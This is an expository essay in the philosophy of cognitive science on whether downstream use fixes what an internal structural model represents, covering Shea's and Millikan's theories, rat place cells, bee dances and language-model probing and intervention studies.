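# Whether downstream use fixes what an internal structural model is about

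## Structural correspondence and why it leaves the target open

An internal structural model is a set of states inside a system, such as a brain or an artificial neural network, whose relations to one another match the relations among some set of things outside the system. On a town map, for example, points that are close together correspond to places that are close together on the ground. Cognitive scientists have proposed internal models of space, social relations and causes, and researchers have found patterns inside language models that match colours, dates and places. The philosophical question is what makes such a model about one thing when its structure fits many other things equally well. Most defenders of structural models now appeal to use, meaning what the rest of the system does with the model and why that works.

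A made-up case shows the difficulty. A system has five internal states that differ only in strength, such as the number of pulses a cell fires per second. The states can be compared with five stations on a railway line, five dates, or five cities ranked by how often a large body of text names them.

| State | Pulses per second | Station, km from the western end | Date | City, times named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
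| v1 | 10 | Alder, 0 | 1066 | P, 40 |
| v2 | 20 | Birch, 2 | 1492 | Q, 90 |
| v3 | 30 | Cedar, 3 | 1789 | R, 300 |
| v4 | 40 | Elder, 7 | 1914 | S, 1,100 |
| v5 | 50 | Fir, 12 | 1969 | T, 5,000 |

Further down the table, the states get stronger, the stations lie further east, the dates get later and the cities appear more often. The order of the states matches the order in all three columns exactly.

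Each of the five states is a *vehicle*, an internal state that is a candidate for representing something. The *target* is the thing or domain the structure is about. The *content* is what a vehicle, or a relation between vehicles, represents about the target, and it can be true or false. The fact that v2 is weaker than v4 has the content that Birch lies west of Elder if the target is the railway, and that 1492 came before 1914 if the target is the list of dates. If the railway company rebuilt Birch station at the eastern end of the line, the model would be wrong with the railway as its target but still right with the dates as its target.

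### What a structural correspondence is

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a definition that makes the notion of fit exact. As Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, puts it, let V be a relation between vehicles and H a relation between entities in the world. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if and only if there is a function f that maps the vehicles onto the entities and, for every i and j,

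V(vi, vj) ↔ H(f(vi), f(vj)).

V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the two things f maps them to. In the railway example, V is "is weaker than", H is "lies west of", and f maps each state to the station in its row. V(v2, v4) and H(Birch, Elder) are both true, while V(v4, v2) and H(Elder, Birch) are both false. The five states form 25 ordered pairs, counting each state paired with itself. V holds for ten of them, and H holds for only the ten corresponding pairs of stations. All 25 pairs also match if H is "is earlier than" and f maps the states to the dates, or if H is "is named less often than" and f maps them to the cities.

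Each of these maps is an *isomorphism*, so it is one-to-one and can be reversed to map stations to states. Shea requires only a *homomorphism*, which lets two vehicles map to the same entity. If the system had a sixth state, also at 30 pulses a second, that state and v3 could both stand for Cedar, and the correspondence would still hold.

The definition does not require V and H to be alike, so firing rates can correspond to places. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a correspondence preserves a pattern of relations and need not duplicate the relation itself. A brain or a network can therefore hold a model of a railway without containing anything laid out like one. The same feature of the definition also allows the dates and the cities as targets.

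### Why correspondences are cheap

Every relation so far has been one that anybody would recognise. But logicians often treat a relation as just a set of ordered pairs, and on that definition correspondences are trivially easy to find.

We can match the states with the stations at random: v1 with Elder, v2 with Alder, v3 with Fir, v4 with Birch, and v5 with Cedar. "Weaker than" then no longer corresponds to "west of", since v1 is weaker than v2 and Elder is not west of Alder. But we can define a new relation, V\*, which holds between two states exactly when the first one's station lies west of the second one's. V\* puts the states in the order v2, v4, v5, v1, v3, and under the random matching it corresponds to "west of" without exception, because we defined it to do so. We can also keep "weaker than", choose any one-to-one map, and define a relation on the stations that fits. Shea works through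 the argument with a troop of macaques and their dominance hierarchy, where it requires only as many vehicles as monkeys. He remarks that, by the same reasoning, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India before anyone surveyed the country.

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) argued that any collection of things can have any structure that its number of members allows. He concluded that Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the unperceived world left us knowing little more than how many things there are. Newman added that requiring "real" relations instead of invented ones does not help, because trivial but real relations are easy to find and Russell had no way to say which relations were important.

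This argument shows only that *some* relation on the vehicles fits. Five states and five stations allow 120 one-to-one maps, each with its own V\*. But if both relations are named in advance, such as "weaker than" for the states and "west of" for the stations, exactly one of the 120 maps preserves them. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea (2013) draws this contrast between requiring a structure-preserving map between two bare sets, which is trivial, and requiring one between two sets whose structure is already given, which is very demanding. So a researcher's report that distances between a network's states match distances between cities can be false, and is informative if true.

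Naming the relations in advance solves the problem of the Horse Guards pebbles but not that of the dates, because the five states fit both "earlier than" and "west of", and neither relation was invented for the occasion. Science has many similar cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) notes that a pendulum and an electric circuit with a condenser and a solenoid share one mathematical structure, and that Newton's law of gravity has the same form as Coulomb's law of electrostatic attraction. Johnson's *Structural Semantics* (2002) calls this the uniqueness problem: a representation always maps homomorphically to more than one system in the world, so a theory that requires only a homomorphism cannot assign it a single target.

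Fit is also too strict a criterion for the target. If the target were whatever the structure matches, the states would stop being about the railway on the day Birch station moved to the eastern end of the line, because they would no longer match it. They could therefore never be *wrong* about the railway. The encyclopedia raises this objection against the bare isomorphism view, on which a misrepresentation is not a representation at all. Error is possible only if something other than present fit determines the target.

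### What fit leaves open

Four questions must be settled before a structure has definite content. It helps to treat them separately, because evidence that settles one may not bear on the others.

The correspondence also depends on which relation between the internal states counts. The five states differ in strength, but the cells behind them may also differ in position, in the timing of their pulses, or in colour. Williams borrows Shea's example of neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to mirror a relation in the environment. Nobody thinks the colours represent anything, since nothing in the brain responds to them.

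*Which domain the structure matches.* This is the choice between stations, dates and cities.

Once both relations are fixed, a simple ranking determines which vehicle goes with which item, because the weakest state can only go with the westernmost station. Some other structures allow several pairings. Shea describes a music class in which four children sit in a circle, each with a parent, so the parents are seated in the same order as the children. Matching each child with its own parent preserves the relation "next on the left", but so does matching each child with the parent one seat further round. There are four such rotations, and nothing in the pattern favours the one that pairs children with their own parents.

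Structural correspondence also leaves the model's scale open. The states are evenly spaced, at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 pulses, but the stations are not. The model therefore fits the line perfectly if only order matters, but is badly wrong if the gaps between states stand for distances. Even a model with the right proportions needs a unit. Two points 6.5 cm apart on a map can represent towns 65 km or 6.5 km apart without any difference in the marks.

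### Why structure still matters, and the appeal to use

Structure still interests philosophers working on content because it lets a system reason with a stand-in. To find out whether Cedar lies between Birch and Fir, the system can compare v3 with v2 and v5, without anyone making the trip. Chris Swoyer named this "surrogative reasoning" in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as something that any account of scientific representation must explain. Mere labels do not make such reasoning possible. If a diner declares that the salt shaker stands for Madagascar, studying the shaker still teaches no one about Madagascar. Structural accounts also promise to explain how a system could represent things it has never encountered, which is one reason they come up in debates about language models, many of which take in only text.

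A structural correspondence can exist without being used. Vervet monkeys give one alarm call for eagles, another for leopards and a third for snakes. Eagles are usually found higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so a relation on the three calls corresponds exactly to "higher than". Shea, who constructs the example, observes that the monkeys do not use this relation. A vervet that hears the eagle call responds to it without comparing it with the other two.

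Use-based accounts turn this observation into a rule that the target is the domain whose match with the model explains why the processing that uses the model succeeds. Suppose a train's controller contains the five states, compares the state for the present station with the state for the destination, and drives east if the first is weaker. The train arrives where it should partly because weaker states go with stations further west. If that match were spoiled, the train would set off the wrong way, but a change in how often people write about city Q would not affect it. On this rule, the states are therefore about the stations. Williams reports broad agreement on the general shape of this answer, and *Structural representations*, a paper in defence of it, describes structural similarity as the "fuel of success". People disagree about the details. Ruth Millikan looks to what the consumer of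 a representation needs to do its job, Shea looks to whether the system can exploit the correspondence, and Robert Cummins holds that a structure has its content before anything uses it.

### Activations, layers, probes and interventions

Researchers can directly observe and change the processing in an artificial neural network to a degree that no one can in an animal. Five concepts are enough to follow what they do.

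A network consists of many simple units. For each input, every unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers it receives and from connection weights adjusted during training. The activations of n units form a list of n numbers, or equivalently a point in n-dimensional space. These points are the usual candidates for vehicles, and the distances and directions between them are candidates for V.

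The units are arranged in layers. A language model's input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer transforms what it receives from earlier layers, and the final output is a probability for every possible next token.

*Downstream computation* is the processing that takes a given activation as input and leads to the output. For an activation in the tenth layer of thirty, it is what layers eleven to thirty do. It corresponds to the controller in the train, and a use-based account has to be based on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives the general idea that content depends on what the system is set up to do with a state as well as on what produces the state.

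A probe is a separate, usually very simple program that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used probes to recover the dates of events and the locations of landmarks from two families of language models, Llama-2 and Pythia. They found directions in the activation space along which events were ordered by date. This is strong evidence of a correspondence, but the network's later layers may not read the dates as the probe does. A good fit also doesn't determine which domain the structure is about. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the arrangement of activations for colour words modestly matches the arrangement of the colours themselves. Williams notes that the model might be exploiting a match with the way people *use* colour words, which has a similar structure.

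Researchers intervene on a network by changing an activation while it runs and observing the effect on its output. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) studied how models answer questions about capital cities. They found that at certain layers the network adds a particular list of numbers to its activations, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same list themselves in the middle of a question about China, the output moved towards "Beijing". According to Williams, the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Where it worked, it gave evidence, which no probe can give, that later layers respond to a difference between activations and do so in much the same way whichever country the question is about.

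Even when interventions are taken into account, correspondences can be too easy to find, because the map from activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm still has to be chosen. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a theorem about networks that solve a task, are large enough, and lose almost no information from layer to layer. If there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any such network implements *every* algorithm for the task, even by a test that includes interventions. One remedy the paper considers is to use an independently supported account of representational content to rule out some of the maps.

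## Millikan's account of content fixed by the consumer

The philosopher Ruth Millikan set out a use-based theory of content in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. On her theory, what a sign represents depends on what the animal or mechanism that responds to it needs from the world to succeed. Philosophers call theories of this kind *teleosemantic* because they derive content from function.

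### Functions and Normal conditions

On Millikan's account, every sign has a *producer* that makes it and a *consumer* that acts on it. For example, a beaver that slaps its tail when it senses danger is a producer, and the beavers that hear the slap and take cover are consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, as when one brain system forms a state that another uses to guide movement.

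The *proper function* of a thing is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) illustrate this with the heart in their *Introduction* to the essay collection *Millikan and Her Critics*. Hearts exist today because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function, because its function depends on history. A thing can even have a function that its kind rarely performs. Millikan (2021) notes in *A Bet With Peacocke*, a reply to the philosopher Christopher Peacocke first published in 1995, that most sperm never get near an egg, although their tails have the function of propelling them into one.

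New things can have proper functions too. A chameleon's pigment system has the function of matching its skin to the surface it is on. If a chameleon climbs onto a surface its ancestors never encountered, the resulting skin pattern has the function of hiding it there, even if no chameleon has had that pattern before. The pigment system's function is *relational*, meaning that it concerns the relation between skin and surface, not a fixed set of patterns.

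*Normal conditions*, which Millikan writes with a capital N, are the conditions that a short, general explanation of past successes has to mention. They need not be usual. When beavers escaped danger by responding to a slap, one such condition was that there was danger at the time. For Millikan, the content of a sign that describes the world is the condition that has to hold for the sign's consumer to do its job in the historically Normal way, so the slap represents danger.

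Fleeing beavers also need oxygen, so Millikan's account must exclude oxygen from the content of a tail slap. She answers that the time and place of slaps vary with the time and place of danger, but not with oxygen. A condition can be part of a sign's content only if different signs correspond to different states of that condition according to a *mapping rule*.

### The honeybee dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the bees that watch it fly off to look for the nectar. The angle of the dance from the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, as seen from the hive, and the waggles correspond to the distance to the nectar.

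Suppose a forager dances at 40 degrees to the vertical. The dance causes the watching bees to fly at 40 degrees from the direction of the sun, and the flight normally succeeds only if there is nectar in that direction. A dance at 10 degrees causes a different flight, which succeeds if there is nectar at 10 degrees. In most of the cases in which dances led bees to food, there was nectar at θ from the sun when the dance was at θ to the vertical. This generalisation is the mapping rule for direction, and it gives the content of every dance.

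The rule also covers dances that no bee has performed before. Shea imagines that, by chance, no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees. If one now does, its dance has the function of sending watchers 84 degrees from the sun, and the dance is true if there is nectar in that direction. Similarly, a dance that combined 84 degrees with 300 metres would have a content even if bees had only ever danced the two separately.

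The same reliance on history makes error possible. If a forager dances at 40 degrees when the nectar is at 70, the dance still represents nectar at 40 degrees, so it is false. Fred Dretske's 1981 theory, which explains content by the information a signal carries, has trouble with such errors. On that theory, as *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes it, a signal carries information about a property only if the two vary together as a matter of law. If the signal guarantees that the property is present, it is hard to see how the signal could be wrong.

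Bees that follow a false dance can still find nectar. Millikan describes a case in which a strong east wind blows them onto a patch west of the place indicated. In another of her cases, a trap at the indicated place catches the bees, and its owner carries them to a good nectar site. A true dance, however, does the bees no good if a bee-eater is waiting on the route. None of this affects the content of the dances, because Millikan looks for the one explanation that covers most past successes and ignores whatever would explain a single lucky flight.

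### How the producer limits the target

Bees also need moderate weather, clean air and an uneclipsed sun, and Millikan excludes these conditions as she excluded the beavers' oxygen. Foragers cannot systematically vary their dances with the state of the air, and watchers could not use such variation. Her theory therefore also places requirements on the producer. Evolution must have designed the producer to make signs that fit the mapping rule on which the consumer depends, and the producer must have had a way of doing so that worked under at least some conditions. Millikan says she left this point out of her much-discussed 1989 paper, "Biosemantics".

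Millikan uses her account to answer Peacocke, who thought that it makes the contents of beliefs too narrow. A belief about all stars covers stars so distant that nothing about them can ever affect the believer. If usefulness fixes content, he objects, the belief should be about only the stars that can make a difference. Millikan replies that no belief-forming mechanism could sort facts by whether they will one day affect the believer, and that such sorting would be of no use to a consumer. If people have special mechanisms for general beliefs, those mechanisms proved useful on small domains, as when someone believes that all the cookies are gone and has reason to care about every cookie.

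The rule sometimes gives a target that seems too remote. Peter Godfrey-Smith considers a state that an animal forms in response to one condition but that helps it only because a second condition usually accompanies the first. On Millikan's theory, the state is about the second condition, however poorly the animal can detect it. In an example by Paul Pietroski, a creature responds to the light of dawn with a state that, on her theory, means there are no predators in that direction. Ryder and colleagues report two replies from Millikan. The first is that many signs share a cause with what they are about, as beliefs about the future do. The second is that Pietroski's example seems odd partly because it credits the whole creature with a content that belongs to a mechanism inside it. These replies make the verdict easier to accept, but on her theory the state is still about predators, not light.

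Godfrey-Smith also doubts that every internal model has a separate consumer. Some research on rat navigation suggests that nothing in the rat reads its internal map as a distinct step. Millikan agrees that no reader is needed, and allows the producer and consumer to share parts and even to work at the same time. This concession is sensible, but it means one cannot always find the consumer by looking for a separate component.

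### Why Millikan asks for structure

Millikan adds to this rule the requirement that a sign belong to a structured system. In a passage that Shea quotes from the 1984 book, Millikan says that a true sign has transformations that correspond one-to-one to transformations of what it signifies. Each transformed sign must have the correspondingly transformed condition as its own Normal condition. For example, if a bee turns its dance 10 degrees further from the vertical, the dance represents nectar 10 degrees further from the sun. Shea finds the same requirement in "Biosemantics" and in Millikan's later books.

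Millikan wants the requirement to explain *productivity*, a system's capacity to represent conditions it has never represented before. She also gives it a more basic task. In *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), she says that teleosemantic theories explain only how representations can be false and "must ride on more basic theories of representation". Her own more basic theory is that a true sign pictures, or is isomorphic to, what it represents.

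The obvious worry is that isomorphisms are cheap, as Newman argued against Russell. Godfrey-Smith pressed this objection against Millikan in 1996.

### Shea's argument that the requirement is idle

Shea's 2013 paper defends Millikan's theory by arguing that it does not need the isomorphism at all. Suppose that function has already given each sign its content, with no two signs sharing one. Let I be the assignment that takes each sign to its content, and let f be any operation that turns one sign into another. There is then always a matching operation g on the contents:

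g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))).

To find g(y), we take the sign whose content is y, apply f to it, and look up the content of the result. This always works because we defined g in terms of I and f.

Shea illustrates the point with two invented codes for distance, I and I\*. (Real honeybees waggle for longer when the food is further away, but the argument works for any code.)

| Waggles | Distance under I | Distance under I\* |
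|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Under I, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. I\* assigns the same five distances to the dances in no particular order. Let f be "add one waggle" and g the matching operation on distances. Under I\*, one waggle means 75 metres and two waggles mean 300 metres, so g(75 m) is 300 metres. Likewise, g(300 m) is 60 metres, g(60 m) is 150 metres and g(150 m) is 100 metres. This g is an odd operation, but it matches f exactly. Under I, the matching operation is tidier. It takes a distance d to 300d/(300 + d), so 300 becomes 150, then 100, 75 and 60. Both codes meet Millikan's requirement, and so would any other code that gave the five dances five different distances.

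Either code would also work equally well for the bees. If watchers had evolved to fly 75 metres after one waggle and 300 metres after two, and foragers had danced accordingly often enough, the dances would still have led to nectar. Millikan's theory would then make I\* the content of the dances. She accepts this, and writes that isomorphisms can be "as bizarre, as gruelike, as you please" ("gruelike" refers to Nelson Goodman's artificial colour "grue").

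Shea concludes that the isomorphism is a by-product. The bees succeeded because there was nectar at the right place when foragers danced in a certain way, and that fact singles out one of the many mappings that exist. So the ease of finding isomorphisms is no objection to Millikan, since the isomorphism does not fix the content.

The two codes do differ when a bee makes a new dance. If bees respond to the number of waggles through a single mechanism that follows the formula, six waggles would mean 50 metres under I, but I\* is a list with no sixth entry. Shea therefore attributes productivity to the regular way the mechanism works. A matching g exists in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

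### A dilemma for use-based accounts of models

The argument creates a problem for anyone who holds both that an internal model represents by its structure and that use determines what the model is about. If use alone gives every vehicle its content, the structure contributes nothing to what the model represents. *Teleosemantics* explains, for example, that vervets run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call, and that each response fixes the content of its call. The correspondence with "higher than" then follows automatically from these contents, and it doesn't explain what the calls mean or why they help.

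Structure helps fix content only if use leaves some of the content unsettled. The train controller only compares states and has no special response to v3, so v3's connection with Cedar must depend partly on its place in the order. But once structure has to settle part of the content, the surplus of correspondences matters again. A system that used a model of the music class only to work out who sits next to whom would do equally well under any of the four pairings, so this use would not determine which parent a given vehicle stands for.

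A use-based account of structural models therefore has to let both use and structure help fix content. Use must determine enough to exclude the unwanted targets, but not so much that the vehicles could have been an unordered list.

### Natural relations and Millikan's reply

Shea proposes a division of this kind as a repair. He observes that the Survey of India needed years to make its maps, which would be puzzling if any isomorphism were as good as any other. He suggests that the useful ones join natural relations on both sides. The consumer must be able to detect and respond to the relation between the vehicles, and what that relation corresponds to in the world must be able to affect whether the consumer's behaviour succeeds. A visitor to Oxford can measure two routes on a map and take the shorter. This works because the route that is shorter on the map is also shorter on the ground. The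 correspondence need not be exact, since a map with one point slightly out of place is still useful. In Shea's view, the bee dance fails this test because watchers do not use the relations between dances.

The word "natural" excludes made-up relations such as V\* and the g that goes with I\*, but it does not exclude the dates as a target for the five states. Only the condition about success can do that, so how much the repair achieves depends on how precisely one can say what a system's success depends on.

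Millikan replied to Shea in the same volume. According to Ryder and colleagues, she generally accepts his main point and says that by "isomorphism" she had always meant a correspondence between natural relations. But she denies that codes like I\* are unproductive. She counts them as a weaker kind of natural isomorphism, which she calls *substitutional* correspondence, as opposed to the *projectable* kind Shea has in mind. She also rejects his claim that the bees rely only on a correlation between dances and nectar. A correlation shows how foragers come to make true dances, she argues, but a bee watching a dance does just as well if the dance is true by accident. She makes a similar point about a person who infers from bad evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room. If he happens to be there, the belief serves its consumer as well as one based on good evidence would.

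The Dennett case is a good reason to think that consumers need true signs, however the signs arise. It does not show that consumers need the relations *between* signs, because bees that used I\* would also do well with a dance that was true by accident. If a substitutional correspondence satisfies Millikan's requirement, so does a bare list, and the order of the signs still does not help fix what they mean.

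## Shea's account of exploitable structural correspondence

Shea's repair of Millikan's theory required natural relations on both sides of a correspondence. He later replaced naturalness with conditions on the particular system. In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014), he argued that a correspondence can help fix content only if a system uses it, and therefore only if the system is able to use it. His 2018 book spells out what it takes for a system to use a correspondence and to be able to use one.

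### Two conditions and a third

Shea calls a structural correspondence between a relation V on a system's vehicles and a relation H on things in the world *exploitable* if:

(i) the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V; and

(ii) H, and the things that stand in it, matter to the system.

The train controller meets the first condition because it compares v1 with v4 in the same way it compares v2 with v5. Its response depends on the relation and not on the particular pair, as "systematically" requires. If V comes in degrees, the response must follow the degrees. For example, a process that responds to differences in firing time should treat gaps of one, two and three milliseconds in a regular way. Sensitivity is causal, so the colours of neurons fail this condition however well they match something outside.

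What matters to a system depends on its *task functions*, which are roughly the outcomes that it reliably produces and that selection, learning, survival or design has stabilized. Arriving at the right station is such an outcome for the train, so the order of the stations matters to it but the order of the dates does not.

The restrictions on V and H differ because the two relations have different roles. V has to make a difference inside the system, so the processing must be able to respond to it. H has to affect whether the system's behaviour succeeds, but nothing inside the system needs to detect it, just as the controller cannot sense that Birch lies west of Elder.

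Learning can make a correspondence exploitable. To a small child, "one", "two" and "three" are just sounds. Once the child knows the sequence by heart, each word tends to call up the next, which gives the child a relation between words that matches the order of the numbers. In other cases the relation already exists and the processing becomes sensitive to it. Before either change, Shea counts the correspondence as only *potentially* exploitable, and it fixes no content.

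To count as representation, an exploitable correspondence must also be exploited. Shea calls this an "unmediated explanatory structural correspondence", meaning that the correspondence directly explains how the system performs its task functions. Suppose the railway climbs steadily from west to east. The five states then also match the order of the stations by altitude. But the train arrives because weaker states correspond to stations further west, and altitude helps explain this only because the higher stations happen to lie further east. The correspondence with altitude is therefore mediated, and the states do not represent altitude.

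When a system exploits a correspondence, the relation V holding between two vehicles represents that the relation H holds between the two corresponding things. Shea offers this as a sufficient but not necessary condition for content. On his theory, states can also get content from correlations that a system exploits, as a vervet's eagle call does.

### The rat's place cells

The main example is the rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported in 1971 that some of its cells fire when the rat is in a particular area. One of these *place cells* might fire when the rat is in the top right corner of a square arena, and another when it is halfway down the left side. Together, an array of place cells indicates the rat's location very accurately.

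So far this is only a set of correlations. A rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top right corner fires, without using any relation between that cell and the others. The cells also do not form a map in the brain tissue. Artiga (2026) notes in *Understanding Structural Representations* that adjacent cells are no more likely than any other pair to stand for neighbouring places, except perhaps within small clusters.

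The important relation is *co-activation*, the tendency of cells for nearby places to activate one another. A rat exploring an arena passes through neighbouring places in quick succession, so their cells also fire in quick succession, which could build up the connections between them.

When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells fire "offline", without being driven by its current location. Some offline sequences correspond to routes the rat has taken before, and others to a route it is about to take to a place where it has found or seen food.

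Shea supposes that the rat uses these sequences to choose a route. If one sequence reaches the cell for the food's location in three steps and another takes six, the rat follows the three-step route and gets to the food sooner. This works because each step from cell to cell corresponds to a short distance on the ground. If the cell for one corner tended to activate the cell for the opposite corner, a three-step sequence could stand for a long walk, and the rat could choose the longer route.

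Both conditions hold. The process that chooses a route counts every co-activation as one step, and distance matters to a rat that is trying to reach food. The correspondence also explains the rat's success, so when one cell activates another, this represents that the two corresponding places are near each other. Shea (2023) explains in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure* that the vehicle of this content is the chain of firing itself, not the lasting wiring that produces it.

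The evidence that rats pick the shortest sequence is weaker than the evidence that the sequences occur. Shea says that the search runs in parallel across the whole array, and that the simpler picture, in which the rat lines up several sequences and compares them, is probably wrong. In some models, a signal spreads outwards from the cell for the food's location. In another, the network's activity settles on the shortest route by itself. Co-activation still affects the outcome in these models, but it is harder to separate from the process that reads it, and condition (i) requires some such separation.

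### A cell with no location of its own

Each place cell is linked to a location by correlation, since it fires when the rat is there. The structure also represents that two places are near each other. But Shea thinks the structure can sometimes supply the location too. He imagines adding a cell that takes part in the offline sequences but never responds to where the rat is. If it is co-activated with the cells for two neighbouring places, it represents a place close to both. An unlabelled dot on a map represents a town in the same way, through its distances from the labelled dots.

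But the new cell depends on its neighbours. If *no* cell responded to location, the pattern of co-activation would fit a square arena in eight ways, because quarter turns and reflections of a square leave the distances unchanged. The music class had the same problem with its four rotations. Correlations between some of the cells and places rule out seven of the eight arrangements. Shea therefore says that much of the determinacy in the rat's map comes from the two sources of content having to agree.

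### The car with a slotted card

Robert Cummins's driverless car, from a 1996 book, has no brain but passes the same test. A card with a winding slot runs through the car. As the car moves, cog wheels on the rear axle pull the card along, and a pin in the slot steers the wheels. Where the slot lies right of centre, the car turns right. If the bends in the slot match the bends in a maze, the car gets through without hitting the walls.

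Suppose one centimetre of card corresponds to one metre of track. The car starts at the entrance with the pin at the start of the slot. After three metres the card has moved three centimetres, to a point where the slot veers right, so the car turns right just as the track does, although nothing in the car detects the bend. The car relies on the pin's first position correlating with the starting place, and on the turning of the cogs correlating with the distance travelled. It also relies on distances along the card matching distances along the track.

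The example alone does not give the car a task function, so Shea supposes that a designer built it to reach the end and that a mechanism sets the pin correctly for different starting places. He adds that if the car instead constantly detected its location and moved the pin to the corresponding point, it would drive in exactly the same way, but distances along the card would no longer explain how it did so. Observing how well a system performs is therefore not enough to tell whether it exploits a structure.

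### Bee dances and other organized signs

Bee dances fail the first condition, because watching bees never compare one dance with another. According to Shea, the dances do have *organization*, a term he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. A family of signs is organized when a single rule gives all of them their contents and similar signs get similar contents. Paul Revere's lanterns, which signalled the approach of the British army, were not organized. One lantern meant that the army was coming by land and two meant by sea, but it could just as well have been the other way round. If a brighter lantern had meant a larger army, the signals would have been organized. Vervet calls, like Revere's lanterns, are not organized.

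Organizing signs into a family has advantages. One mechanism can handle the whole family, including signs nobody has used before, and a slightly inaccurate dance still sends bees to roughly the right place. Organized signs are also useful for calculation. If the firing rates of two neurons stand for two numbers of objects, a third neuron that fires at the sum of their rates can stand for the total. The third neuron responds to the two rates, but the relation between those rates does not represent anything about the objects.

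These families are often called *analogue* representations, although Shea, citing Corey Maley, points out that an organized family need not be continuous. Equating structural representation with analogue representation would make the bee dance count as structural because of the rule that assigns contents to dances, even though no bee uses the relations between the dances.

The same marks can fall under either description, depending on how they are used. Suppose a teacher colours each name on a class list by the pupil's test score, from blue for low to red for high. Looking up one pupil's score uses only the link between that colour and that score, but using the colours to pair up pupils with very different scores relies on the relations between colours.

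### Look-up tables and the charge that structure is idle

The psychologist Randy Gallistel proposed in 1990 that a brain process represents part of the environment when the animal uses a "functioning isomorphism" between the two to adapt its behaviour. This proposal is close to Shea's view and partly inspired it. But Gallistel also accepts *indirect* isomorphisms, in which the order among the symbols comes only from how something interprets them. For instance, written numerals can stand for masses, although the marks have no physical order.

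Shea thinks this is too permissive, because a look-up table would qualify. For the bees that used I\*, the disordered code for distance, we can define a relation that holds between two dances when the first sends bees a shorter distance than the second. This relation puts the dances in the order three waggles, one, five, four, two, and it matches "nearer than" perfectly. But it matches only because of how the bees respond to each dance. The bees do not *use* this order to find the nectar, since it only describes where they fly.

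Shea therefore requires that the relation V among the vehicles exist independently of how downstream processing responds to them. Downstream processing selects which existing relations count, but it cannot create a relation merely by responding differently to different vehicles.

This is how the account avoids Shea's own argument that structure adds nothing. In that argument the matching operation was guaranteed to exist, but nothing guarantees that co-activation matches nearness. Even with every place cell assigned to its place, co-activation could have linked the cells for distant places, and the rat would then have planned bad routes. The rat could not work out which route was shorter from a list of cells and places alone. The structure therefore adds both explanatory power and content to what the list provides.

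On Shea's account, the correspondence must also be part of the reason why the vehicles represent what they do. If someone wrote out a list of names and stipulated that larger type stands for a taller person, relations between the names would represent relations between the people. But they would do so only because of the stipulation, so the list would not meet this requirement.

An artificial neural network can also use its activations as entries in a table. Shea imagines a layer whose activations fall into ten regions, where later layers respond differently to each region but identically to all activations within it. A researcher could still measure distances between activations inside one region, and these might match something in the world, but the network would not use them. If later layers also responded to an activation's position within its region, that position could represent something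 further, such as the size of an object.

There is some evidence of use in the human brain. A 2014 study found that the distances between a person's brain responses to different objects predict that person's own pattern of judgements about which objects are alike. Shea thinks this makes it likely that people compute similarity from those distances. The finding is stronger evidence of use than a match between brain responses and objects would be, because it links differences in the structure to differences in what people do.

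### The objection that structures are only indicators

An *indicator* is a state that tends to occur when some condition holds and that is part of a system for that reason. A standard example is a cell in a frog's visual system that fires at flies and makes the frog snap. Several philosophers argue that structural representations are really indicators. Morgan (2013) raised this objection early, in *Representations gone mental*.

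If they are right, structure would add nothing to correlation in fixing a target. It might also fail to show that a state represents anything at all, because many indicators do not seem to. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives the example of a gun's firing pin. When the pin touches the bullet, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and the designers put the pin there because of this link, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger.

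Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, use the example of a thermostat whose metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its curvatures matches the order of the temperatures. Defenders of structural representation cite this strip as an example, but Dretske had used it as an example of an indicator. Nirshberg and Shapiro compare it with the frog's cell. If the strip keeps its shape while the room warms up, the furnace behaves as before but no longer keeps the room at the right temperature. If the cell fires when no fly is present, the frog snaps as before but catches nothing. In both cases, the link to the world explains the success of the behavior but not the behavior itself. They regard indicators as "a limiting case of structural representations".

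The comparison shows that structures are not the only things that can explain success. But it leaves open whether the *relations* between the strip's states help explain the thermostat's success. According to Facchin, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue that they do not. We can scramble the strip's lengths so that they no longer follow the order of the temperatures. The thermostat will work as well as before, as long as each temperature still produces its own state and each state still produces the right response from the furnace.

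Artiga makes the same point about crickets. Some crickets have a cell that switches on when it detects a bat's ultrasound, which makes the cricket flee. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off. If a drug raised that ratio to 100 but the cell still switched on in response to ultrasound, the cricket would be no easier to catch. By contrast, scrambling the co-activations of the rat's cells would ruin its route planning, even if each cell still fired at its usual location.

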